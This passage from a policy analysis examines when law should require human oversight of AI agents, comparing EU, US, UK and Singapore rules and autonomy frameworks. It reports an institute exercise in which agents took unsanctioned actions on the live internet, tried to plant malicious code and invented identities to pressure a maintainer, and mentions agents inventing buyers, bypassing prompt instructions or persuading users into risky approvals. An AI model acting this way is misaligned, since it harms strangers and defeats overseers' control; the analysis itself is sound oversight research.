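| EU AI Act | Intended purpose | System | None, apart from the exceptions for minor tasks | Provider, under supervision | Design for oversight, and trained overseers | Possibly its maker from December 2027, but not her |

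Like the British Act, the German and UN vehicle rules do not cover the agent because they apply only to vehicles. The agent's work often fits the other definitions, as the teacher's share orders do under MiFID II, but the rules do not apply because she is not the kind of person or firm they regulate.

The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activity, so if the teacher has her agent pick a cleaner from 30 candidates, the 29 it rejects cannot ask her for human intervention under Article 22. The exemption does not cover a company that provides the means of processing the data, so a rejected cleaner might try to use the *SCHUFA* judgment against the agent's maker, arguing that the agent's ranking was the decision. The maker would reply that SCHUFA sold scores it had devised, whereas the teacher chose her own criteria. No court appears to have ruled on this, and the cleaner may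 never learn that an agent was involved.

### Tasks, purposes and domains outside the definitions

Vehicle law and MiFID II each define autonomy around one fixed task, driving or trading, but the agent takes on whatever task the teacher gives it. If she tells it to cut the household's bills by $150 a month, it may change her insurance, savings or medicine. A definition based on one task can cover part of that work but not the agent's choice of where to save, and the agent exercises most of its discretion in making that choice.

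Under both US device law and the EU AI Act, a maker's duties depend on the purpose it declares, and makers of household agents declare very broad purposes. OpenAI advertises Dots as built for "everything", which on its face includes recruitment and credit checks. Unless OpenAI consistently excludes those uses in all its materials, Dots would be high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines, and OpenAI would have to design them for human oversight. But Dots reached the EEA exactly one year before these duties begin, so the duties would apply only if the design later changed significantly. In the United States, such a broad purpose probably helps OpenAI, because it could say that it never intended a medical use.

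Other gaps come from excluding a whole domain. The Pentagon's directive excludes cyberspace capabilities and systems that are not weapons, and the EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. The model that drafts target lists can therefore fall outside both, although the law of war still binds the officer who approves a target. The AI Act also excludes private use, so the teacher does not count as a deployer of the household agent and need not supervise it, even if its maker had to make supervision possible.

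### Harm from a series of small steps

Suppose the agent starts to save the $150. It finds a mail-order pharmacy that charges $35 less for the teacher's blood thinner and moves her prescription there. It cancels a $15 delivery subscription, so her parcels now take eight days to arrive. It requests the next renewal when she has five days of pills left, because that had always been soon enough at the old pharmacy. She goes three days without the drug, which raises her risk of a blood clot.

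Each step is lawful and sensible by itself, and a person reviewing any one of them would probably approve it. The harm comes from the combination, as it would if the agent emptied her brokerage account through many small sales. The definitions apply to single items rather than combinations: a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, a parameter of an order under MiFID II, and a software function under US device law. The agent changed a pharmacy and a delivery date but never recommended a change in treatment.

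### Approval that the user can switch off

At first, the teacher's agent asks before it sends an email or spends money. If it makes 60 requests a day and she answers each in two seconds, she supervises it for two minutes a day. Meta's executives acknowledged that people who must approve every small action may start approving them reflexively, which can undermine safety, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Reflexive approval leaves a gap in oversight wherever a definition counts a human as involved just for being present or having an opportunity to review, as Article 22 does on its most literal reading.

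Meta tries to reduce the number of prompts. When Muse proposes an action, a separate program called Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user. SiliconANGLE reports that Sentinel sends an action to the user only when it finds no existing policy that authorises it. She may pay more attention to a few unusual requests than to a constant stream. But once she has authorised a kind of action, no person reviews later actions of that kind, and her oversight consists of the limits she set in advance.

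She may also be able to remove the confirmation step. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists settings for connected apps that range from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", which lets ChatGPT perform supported actions without further prompts. OpenAI warns that "Allow all actions" carries elevated risk and leaves it out of the standard account-wide menu, but it may be available for an individual app or account. Some actions still need confirmation or are unavailable.

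If the teacher's agent has a similar menu, she can switch from being in the loop to being on the loop in a few seconds. Rules that settle a product's status before sale don't account for this switch. The FDA and the EU AI Act classify software by the use its maker intends, which doesn't change when she changes a setting.

The Pentagon's directive deals with such changes better. If a technician let the target-drafting model send its list straight to a group of drones without an officer's approval, the military would probably need senior approval to use the combined system. The teacher can connect the same model to her savings with no approval beyond what her broker requires.

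### How much autonomy people give agents

The most detailed figures on how people use such settings come from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two samples. The first contains sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and Anthropic can follow these from start to finish. The second contains 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) by agents that customers had built on Claude. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the records instead of reading them.

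Half of Claude Code's runs lasted no more than about 45 seconds before the agent finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest runs are a better guide to where autonomy is going. The run length exceeded by only one run in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell back somewhat. Because it rose smoothly, without a jump at each new model, Anthropic suspects that growing trust and more ambitious projects contributed.

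Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but as users gain experience, more of them switch from approving actions to watching and intervening. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (continuous stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

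The interruptions may reflect continued monitoring by experienced users, as Anthropic suggests, but Anthropic acknowledges that the rate could also have risen because those users attempt harder tasks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). They were mostly managing the quality of the work, and it is unclear whether they would have noticed a dangerous action.

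Claude Code stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation. These stops bring a person back into the task, but only when the agent judges that it needs one.

People appeared to be involved in 87% of the sampled tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on highly complex ones. Anthropic regards these figures as upper limits because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of all the sampled calls, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, and some of those may have been tests.

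Nearly half the calls involved software, and programmers can test code before releasing it. The teacher cannot test a change of pharmacy beforehand, so the figures may be a poor guide to how well people supervise household agents. Comparable figures for Dots or Muse do not appear to be public. In a later Anthropic report on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, average use was 20 hours a week. People who use an agent that much will soon be as experienced as the users who relied more on automatic approval in the first study.

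Anthropic concludes that legislators should not require a human to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the experiments with radiologists and recruiters also give little reason to trust routine sign-offs. Anthropic's argument is weaker against requiring confirmation only for irreversible actions, which made up about one tool call in 125.

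### Model maker, agent builder and user

OpenAI and Meta each make both the agent and the model it runs on. Suppose instead that a start-up built the teacher's agent on another company's model, and that this agent hands the search for a cheaper pharmacy to a third firm's agent.

The EU AI Act divides responsibility among the parties but does not ensure that anyone supervises this agent. The model's provider may have to manage systemic risks, but does not have to monitor what the agent does in one household. The start-up must design for oversight only if the agent is high-risk, and the teacher has no oversight duty because the teacher is not a deployer. British vehicle law avoids this gap by making one named company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives.

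The parties also have different information. Anthropic has no reliable way to link a business customer's separate requests into sessions, so a model maker in its position could see the pharmacy search and the cancelled subscription without knowing they belonged together. The start-up could see both together, though perhaps not how the third firm's agent chose the pharmacy. The teacher knows best how many pills she has left, but she gave the job to an agent so she would not have to think about it.

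### Actions against strangers

Most of the definitions protect people in a recognised role, such as patients, investors, job applicants or road users, but an agent can also act against someone who has no connection with it.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with agents based on seven models. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

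In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the models were not set up as they would be for customers. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it could not succeed within the rules. When AISI published the report, it had found no resulting harm. It did not yet know how likely such behaviour was elsewhere, or when the agents understood that their actions were real.

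None of the regimes in the table would have required a human to oversee the agent on the maintainer's behalf. The agent was not driving, trading or treating a patient, and it made no decision about the maintainer's legal position. The Pentagon's directive excludes cyber operations, and in any case does not bind a British institute. AISI could stop its agents, and did so within an hour of the alarm on 28 July. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran, so it did not know earlier that it had a reason to stop them.

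A household agent could wrong a stranger in more ordinary ways. Meta advertises that Muse can help sell a car for more. Any company's agent given that job might invent a rival buyer to push up the price.

### What existing law already reaches

An opponent of new oversight duties could accept the whole table and still argue that most of the gaps are harmless, because general law covers these cases whether or not the machine was autonomous. In the example of the invented buyer, misrepresentation law may let the real buyer undo the sale or claim damages, and he need not prove anything about the seller's software. In *Quoine*, the Singapore court resolved a dispute over trades between two programs without treating either program as a person.

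Sector law also covers more than the last column shows. The broker must still block the oversized order. A pharmacist who dispenses the blood thinner has professional duties no matter who sent the request, and the prescription service has its own duties. If the teacher pays through OpenAI's wallet and her agent buys the wrong thing, her card's existing protections still apply to eligible disputes. Purchases that Muse makes through the payment service Link can come with free returns and cover for lost or damaged goods. Steele notes that some retailers and service providers have banned agents from their platforms.

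The threat of liability may lead companies to build in human oversight before any statute requires it. The Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible for a crash even though the driver was supposed to be watching, and makers of household agents could be held liable in the same way. OpenAI and Meta already ask for approval of purchases. General law also spares harmless agents the duties designed for dangerous ones, which is an advantage because Anthropic found that most of what agents do is low-risk.

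This view is persuasive for purchases and oversized orders, where the loss is easy to see and an established business is responsible for the transaction. It is less persuasive for the missed pills, because the teacher would have to reconstruct many small steps, show which of them caused her injury, and find out which of three companies was at fault. Each company could blame the other two or her settings.

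Negligence law and criminal hacking laws help the software maintainer least. Negligence law generally compensates people for damage, and he prevented the damage himself. Criminal laws against hacking usually require a person with a guilty state of mind, and nobody at AISI intended the attack. An oversight duty would have mattered to him because it applies before anyone is harmed.

The confirmation steps in today's products are also mostly voluntary. OpenAI expects its users to delegate more, and no regime in the table clearly requires the company to keep asking for their confirmation before a Dot spends their money.

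## Functional definitions that could close the gaps

A law that required a company to keep asking for permission before its agent spends money would first have to specify which software it covers. The term "AI agent" is too vague for this, as *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition. OpenAI uses the term for systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user, while Anthropic reserves it for systems in which a language model directs its own process and its use of tools. In one study the paper cites, some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. Several researchers and governments have therefore tried to define an agent's autonomy by how the agent works, regardless of the job it does or the purpose its maker declares.

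### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement" and distinguishes five levels by the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
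| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and acts |
| 4 | Approver | Responds only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants sign-off for a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can only switch the agent off |

An agent's level of autonomy depends on its design, not its skill, so a very capable agent that has to consult its user before every action has little autonomy. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which in practice depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency.

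"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes that a third party, such as a government institute or a non-profit evaluator, issue autonomy certificates. Each certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays at or below that level, and the third party would run its own tests. In one test, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and it is at Level 5, the highest level, if it reaches the required success rate. Otherwise, a standby user helps a little more in each round until the agent succeeds, and the kind of help it needed indicates its level.

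A new tool or environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer then has to renew it. This would help with agents that change after sale. If the teacher's household agent had a Level 4 certificate, a menu setting that removed every approval would take the agent beyond its certified maximum.

The levels would be harder to use as a trigger for human oversight. Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI agent, so an agent that gets all its approvals from a second agent could be at Level 4 even though no human has approved anything. They also acknowledge that a Level 4 agent that can earn money after one simple approval has risks similar to those of a Level 5 agent that needs none. A duty that began at Level 5 would give developers a reason to add only an approval button and stay at Level 4, much as carmakers have a reason to keep a driving feature at Level 2.

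### What the agent can reach

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) keeps those five levels of autonomy and adds five levels of agency, meaning what a system can perceive and affect. At the first level, an agent works only with material somebody gives it. At the second it can use safe local tools, and at the third it can read outside sources but not change them. At the fourth it can make external changes that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft for a caseworker to amend. At the fifth it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions.

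One proposal treats reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorises it. Prior approval doesn't make a payment to the wrong person any easier to recover. Under the same proposal, designers should choose autonomy and agency together, because people have fewer chances to correct an agent that works alone. An agent that scans new legislation all night and posts summaries for staff can safely have a lot of autonomy, but it is much harder to justify letting an agent file contracts by itself.

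A trigger based on agency would cover an agent with no declared purpose, since software that can pay a pharmacy can do so whether its maker sells it for travel or for "everything". But this scale measures only how hard an action is to undo, which is just part of the risk. It puts buying a $4 notebook at the top level because the purchase is a payment. It puts an agent with read-only access two levels lower, even though that agent could disclose a patient's illness by typing it into a search engine.

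### What the agent may do

*Separating Capability from Permission*, by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026), proposes rating an agent twice. The first rating, from C1 to C5, measures the agent's capability and sets a ceiling on what the company may allow. Reviewers then choose an allowed level from A1 to A5, lowering it until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company should redesign the application before using it.

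At A1, a person does the task and calls on the agent for individual steps. At A2, the agent only advises. At A3, the agent acts under supervision, and each action must have human approval, be reversible or come with a way to limit the damage. At A4, people set the goal and constraints but do not approve individual steps. At A5, the organisation delegates decisions to the agent within fixed policies. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay between A1 and A3.

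This avoids a problem with pure capability tests, such as the one in the UN text on weapons, which also cover machines that people always supervise. A highly capable agent can stay at A3 if it has to wait for approval. The framework also accounts for where the agent works. The researchers consider a coding agent's changes reversible when it saves them to a version-control system, which keeps the earlier versions, but not an agent's commands to a chemical plant.

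However, the company gives itself this permission, and a written limit may not stop the software. The agents in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise took actions that nobody had sanctioned. A law that depends on permission should therefore look at what the agent's access rights and settings make possible, rather than what its instructions forbid.

### The missing confirmation step

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, reject levels of autonomy. They examined eleven frameworks and definitions, including the EU AI Act, and concluded that most describe agents as if they were people who reason and decide. They want regulators to look instead at the software around the model. A chatbot only produces text, but in an agent the surrounding software treats that text as a command, carries it out with a tool, feeds the result back to the model and repeats the process. Osmond and Jego therefore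 define autonomy as "the absence of a human confirmation step" between the model's output and the execution of the command.

An engineer can apply this test by checking whether the software waits for a person's approval before it acts. The test applies to each action separately, so if a teacher turns off approvals for payments but keeps them for email, the result changes only for payments. It also works for jobs that no legislature has listed.

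A legal trigger based on the absence of a confirmation step would cover an agent that sorts holiday photos as readily as one that sells a house. A person could also defeat it by clicking "confirm" without reading. Osmond and Jego are right that a confirmation step is either present or absent for a single action, but an agent that asks before 390 of its 400 actions is different from one that asks before 10. Their own proposed definition of agentic AI refers to "minimal human intervention", which is a matter of degree.

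They also object to rules that would require a new assessment whenever an agent "learns". They point out that the underlying model usually stays fixed after release, and that what looks like learning is stored text that the software adds to the model's input. That is a fair description of most agents, but the stored text can still change how an agent behaves. An agent that has saved the note "she always says yes to refunds" may act differently the next day, even though nobody has retrained the model.

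### Moving liability along with control

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) borrows from British vehicle law the principle that responsibility should move from the user to a company when the user loses control. The policy brief sorts agents into five levels by the range of their tasks, their access to outside tools, and whether the user or the system decides when and how to act. Users would mostly remain liable for agents at Levels 1 to 3, and developers would take on more of the liability at Levels 4 and 5. However, the brief's summary inconsistently places the start of this shift at Level 3.

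Interface would often hold the companies behind an agent jointly responsible, because an injured person cannot easily tell which company made the mistake. That would help the teacher who missed her pills.

The comparison with vehicles has limits. Under the UK Act, a minister decides whether a vehicle passes a single self-driving test, but no authority does the same for household agents. The brief accepts that without such approval, users have to take more care in choosing an agent. It also warns that users who were never liable for a Level 5 agent might deploy it carelessly, a problem known as moral hazard.

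Interface hopes that developers will add approval steps to reduce their liability. Some would probably add useful ones. But a developer could also shift responsibility for a mistake to the teacher by making her approve something she could not assess, which would put her in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A liability rule of this kind therefore needs to take into account whether the approval was informed.

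### Definitions from Singapore and the United States

Singapore launched a framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026, according to Conventus Law. It offers guidance to organisations, according to the digital ministry's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, and does not create a new statutory duty. The current version is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator. It notes that there is no agreed definition of agents, and describes them as usually having some independence in planning, deciding and acting over several steps towards a user's goal.

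The framework separates an agent's "action-space", the range of things its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, the degree to which it can decide how to act. Autonomy in this sense depends on the agent's instructions as well as on human involvement, so an agent that must follow a detailed procedure has less autonomy than one told to use its judgement, even if nobody is watching either. An oversight duty based on this definition could miss a fixed-rule program like Robo-debt.

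IMDA's practical advice would be more useful to a legislator than its definition. It recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions such as deleting data or making payments, and behaviour that is unusual for the agent. Users may add their own limits. Where possible, the system should enforce the approval requirement, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. The system should block the action if the human supervisor is unreachable.

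The US government calls the most capable systems super intelligence, or SI. The voluntary guidance *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, defines SI agents as systems that take in information from their surroundings and act "autonomously" to achieve a goal somebody has set. It does not explain "autonomously", so a court would still have to decide how much human involvement would take a system outside the definition.

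NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" more precisely, as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits on its task or measures for human oversight. Such an event is a reason to shut down the activity, preserve evidence and notify the government. It could be a good trigger for a reporting duty, but a duty meant to prevent the incident would have to apply earlier.

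Other American work is still at the standards stage. NIST's initiative on agents, which ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) announced in February, covers industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on security and identity. According to Pillsbury, a request for information included questions about how companies supervise agents and when agents should refer a matter to a person. None of this work appears to have produced a legal threshold for autonomy.

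### A composite trigger

These proposals can be combined into one trigger. The version below is a synthesis, and no government or researcher mentioned here has proposed it in this form. A human oversight duty would apply to a system when all three of these conditions hold:

1. The system can take an action that has effects outside itself.
2. No person who understands that particular action confirms it before it takes effect.
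3. The action could cause harm that is large or hard to reverse.

A regulator would judge each condition on the system's permitted configuration and foreseeable use. A maker could not avoid the definition by using its terms of service to exclude a use that customers will obviously ask for, but it would not have to anticipate every unusual request.

The first condition comes from the work on agency. The second is Osmond and Jego's missing confirmation step, plus a requirement that the person understand the action. The third reflects the call by Safin and Balta, Zheng and colleagues, and IMDA for more care when an action is hard to undo.

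A person can confirm an action in advance by fixing its essential terms. The teacher confirms each rent payment if she sets up a transfer of $1,200 to her landlord on the first of each month, but not if she tells an agent to pay whatever seems due. Spending limits matter under the third condition instead. An agent whose card allows $50 a month cannot do much financial harm, so its small purchases would need no further oversight.

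Whoever controls the configuration would have to add an informed confirmation step or reduce the possible harm. Where neither is practical, that party would have to monitor the system and be able to stop it in time. For a household agent, the responsible party should normally be the company that offers it, which designs the settings and knows what they allow. A user who removes a safeguard after a clear warning could still share liability for any resulting harm, which would reduce the moral hazard that Interface describes.

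### Five systems under the composite trigger

The same product can be inside or outside the trigger, depending on its configuration and use.

| System | Outside the trigger | Inside the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Heats a living room | Controls a vaccine store where the stock could spoil overnight |
| Spam filter | Moves messages to a folder | Permanently deletes a law firm's messages |
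| Coding agent | Saves changes that engineers can restore | Deletes a live customer database |
| Trading agent | Can trade with only $200 | Can sell the teacher's whole portfolio |
| Chain of agents | Compares pharmacies for a person to choose | Moves a prescription when another agent approves |

The vaccine store shows that the trigger does not depend on sophisticated software. Its operator could meet the duty with a temperature alarm and somebody on call to answer it. A legislature that considered this too broad could limit the duty to software that chooses its own steps, but that would leave out programs like Robo-debt.

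The coding agent shows why the confirmation must concern the particular action. IMDA describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent made by the Chinese company Tencent, which can read files without asking. A user's approval to edit files lasts for one session, but approval to run a type of command can be permanent for a project. Under the composite trigger, that permanent approval would not count as confirmation of a destructive command six months later. CodeBuddy does have two features that bring the user closer to informed confirmation: it explains complex commands in plain language, and it can ask again if a command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious.

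Only a person's approval counts in the chain of agents, whereas Feng and colleagues would also accept an agent as the user. A regulator should also assess the chain as one system. IMDA gives the example of a customer-service agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while another agent blocks refunds to protect revenue. Each agent may pass its own tests, but the customer is still promised a refund that the company does not pay.

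The trigger would also have covered the exercise in which agents acted against the software maintainer. The agents had live internet access, nobody confirmed their actions, and malicious code in a public project can spread to many users before anyone removes it. The institute would have had to restrict that access or watch the exercise as it ran, even though the maintainer had no relationship with the institute.

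### Three hours of approvals or six minutes

Suppose an office agent takes 400 actions a day, and a person needs 30 seconds to understand and approve each one. Approving them all would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. If only 12 of the actions could do serious harm, confirming just those would take 6 minutes, and the person might read each one before approving it.

The saving depends on sorting the actions correctly. Suppose the sorting software catches 95% of the serious actions and wrongly flags 5% of the 388 harmless ones. The person would get about 31 requests a day and spend about 15 minutes on them, which is still manageable. But fewer than two in five requests would concern a serious action, and the software would miss about 219 serious actions a year, which nobody would have confirmed.

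A legislature could require human review at fixed checkpoints, or it could let the agent decide when to ask. Safin and Balta recommend checkpoints for steps that people know in advance will need review, and letting the agent escalate when they can't predict which cases will be difficult. For a legal duty, fixed checkpoints are the safer minimum, because an agent that misjudges an action may also misjudge whether to ask about it. A rule such as "Ask before any payment over $500" is also easy to enforce and audit.

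Fixed categories can also go wrong. Dayos, a business software company in IMDA's case studies, sorted its internal IT requests by the severity of a mistake, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. Its agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%. Dayos classes password resets as fully reversible. However, if the agent gave a new password to an impostor, the company could change the password again but could not recover the files the impostor had already copied. The test therefore has to consider an action's consequences as well as the action itself.

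The teacher's missed pills would be even harder to prevent. A sorter might flag the change of pharmacy because it involved a blood thinner, but it would probably let the agent cancel a $15 delivery subscription. She would have been more likely to avoid the harm if the request to change pharmacy had also included how many pills she had left and how long delivery would take.

### Where the composite could fail

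Read literally, the third condition covers too much. It could apply to a birthday email with a misspelt name, since the email can't be unsent and the mistake might cause slight, permanent embarrassment. A statute would need to set a minimum level of harm, perhaps with a sum of money for financial losses and a list of serious non-financial ones, such as losing medical treatment or a home. This would make the trigger less elegant but much easier to apply.

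Every proposal here is difficult to measure. Interface describes realistic tests of agent autonomy as an open research question, partly because the result depends on tools and on how people use the agent. The composite avoids part of this problem, since an inspector can read permission settings and logs without scoring the whole agent. It is harder to establish whether a confirmation was informed. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how long they take. But if an agent makes a mistake in one action out of 200, a perfect reviewer would reject only 0.5% of its actions, and a careless one might reject none. An inspector would struggle to tell them apart without looking at response times or planting some known mistakes.

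A company could also split an action to stay below a threshold. If the law required confirmation for sales above $500, an agent could sell $20,000 of shares in 50 sales of $400. The law should therefore count actions that serve the same instruction together, and set a limit for a period as well as for a single action. This is difficult when several companies' agents share the work. A reliable way to identify agents would help, and the US standards institute is working on one. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues the institute's series on agents' identity and authorisation. Identification would show which agents took part, but somebody would still have to decide which of their actions belonged together.

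Fewer requests should reduce approval fatigue but would not eliminate it. IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, and a written reason before the person approves or rejects a high-risk action. Feng and colleagues raise the more troubling possibility that an agent with aims contrary to its user's could gradually persuade a disengaged user to approve risky actions. An agent that writes its own approval requests controls much of what the user knows, so a separate program should supply the basic facts, such as the amount, the recipient and whether the user can cancel.

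Definitions can also become obsolete. Zheng and colleagues advise basing levels on observable behaviour and decision-making authority rather than on particular models or technical designs. Osmond and Jego's wording could become obsolete because it refers to a model's text output, and a future agent might control its tools without producing text. The composite does not mention models, but it assumes that an informed person improves the decision, which may not remain true. Feng and colleagues note that involving users in tasks too complex for them to understand may introduce mistakes. A legislature could provide for this by letting a company replace confirmation with another safeguard if the company can show that the safeguard prevents more harm.

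### Duties with no autonomy test

The alternative is to drop autonomy from the law and attach the duty to the activity or the harm. The American market access rule already does this for brokers, who must block erroneous orders whatever their source. A similar rule could require every bank to hold an unusually large transfer until the customer confirms it, or every pharmacy to check that a patient will not run out of a critical medicine when she changes supplier. Neither the bank nor the pharmacy would have to know whether an AI agent had sent the request.

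Such rules are hard to evade by redesigning the software, and they also protect people from human mistakes. The pharmacy rule would probably have helped the teacher more than the composite trigger would have, because it deals directly with the gap in her supply. Regulators would also not have to argue about whether a click was informed.

Activity rules work best when a recognised business, such as a broker, bank or pharmacy, controls the last step before the harm. No such business stands between the maintainer of a public software project and a stranger's agent. A household agent does so many kinds of work that a legislature would need a long list of rules, which would still miss some harms. Some oversight duties also make sense only with an autonomy test. A limit on the size of an order can apply to everyone, but a law can hardly require a person to supervise every payment that another person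 makes by hand.

A rule based on harm could cover unexpected activities. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm even if it took reasonable care, just as a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite. Interface suggests that strict liability might suit Level 5 agents, and perhaps Level 4 agents with weak built-in checks. A legislature could extend it to any software that causes a specified harm, however autonomous the software is. Companies would then choose whichever safeguards reduced their losses most, including human review where it works.

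That flexibility is an advantage over a prescribed confirmation step. But the injured person would still have to discover that software was involved and prove that it caused the harm. The company might be unable to pay for a very large loss, and compensation does not bring back a life or undo the theft of a secret. Strict liability would also have done little for the software maintainer, who suffered no obvious loss. The composite trigger has an advantage for actions like those because its duty begins before the agent acts.
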